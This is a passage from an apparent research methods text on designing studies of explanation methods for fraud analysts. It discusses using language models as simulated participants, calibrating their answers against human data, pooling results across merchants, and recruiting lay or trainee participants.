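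Randomisation is mainly useful because it makes the arms of an experiment comparable, but it can fail to do so when the participants are simulated. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out about the person it is playing. If the prompt says only "a fraud analyst", a technical explanation may lead the model to play a more experienced analyst than a plain score would. Researchers can check for this by asking the simulated analysts about something the screen can't change, such as their age or years of experience, and seeing whether the answers differ between arms. Specifying the relevant traits in the prompt reduces the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes makes it worse.

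False positives are a particular worry when language models stand in for people in studies of explanations, which often have little effect on people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. Suppose 4 of 20 explanation methods really help. At those rates, a simulated study would approve about three of the four that help and 13 of the 16 that don't. A researcher would do about as well by choosing methods at random. The true false positive rate could be lower, because some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects.

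Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses human answers to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form:

estimate = average of many simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) on shared cases

Suppose a model predicts that analysts would decline 20% of 10,000 transactions. On 500 of these that the analysts also reviewed, it predicts 21%, but they decline 17%. The corrected estimate is 20 + (17 − 21), or 16%. This correction removes the model's average error if the shared cases are representative. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual decisions. If the correlation between predicted and actual decisions is 0.5, then even with unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting, 500 human decisions give an estimate only as precise as about 670 would alone. Researchers also can't use the correction to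 learn about analysts who weren't in the human sample.

### More sites, shared tasks and lay participants

Pooling studies from several merchants adds both transactions and analysts. If the effect were the same everywhere, a pooled study of five merchants, with 75 frauds per arm at each, could reliably detect an 11-point change in recall, but detecting a five-point change would take about 21 merchants. The effect probably varies between sites, which is a reason to prefer several small sites to one large one, because the differences between them show how well a result generalizes.

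The merchants would need to agree on the screens and all record the true outcome, the action, the amount and the time taken for each transaction. Researchers could then calculate recall for all the sites and PDR with each merchant's own costs. A merchant that couldn't release its transactions could still share its estimated effect and standard error. If every site used the same design, though, its weaknesses could affect all the results.

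Shared task libraries would spare each team the work of preparing realistic cases and agreeing on the right answers. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected "huge economies of scale". But a library doesn't supply experts, and tasks that suit many organisations may leave out local options such as escalation. To include escalation, fraud researchers would have to store a senior analyst's verdict and review time with each transaction, so that escalating it had a realistic result and took a realistic amount of time.

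The reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, far more than a fraud desk could supply. Lay participants can show whether the instructions make sense and whether the coloured list is readable, but they are less suited to showing which explanation will help experts most. Trainees are a possible compromise. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who use trainees should also give some of the same cases to a few experts, to check whether the explanation affects both groups the same way.
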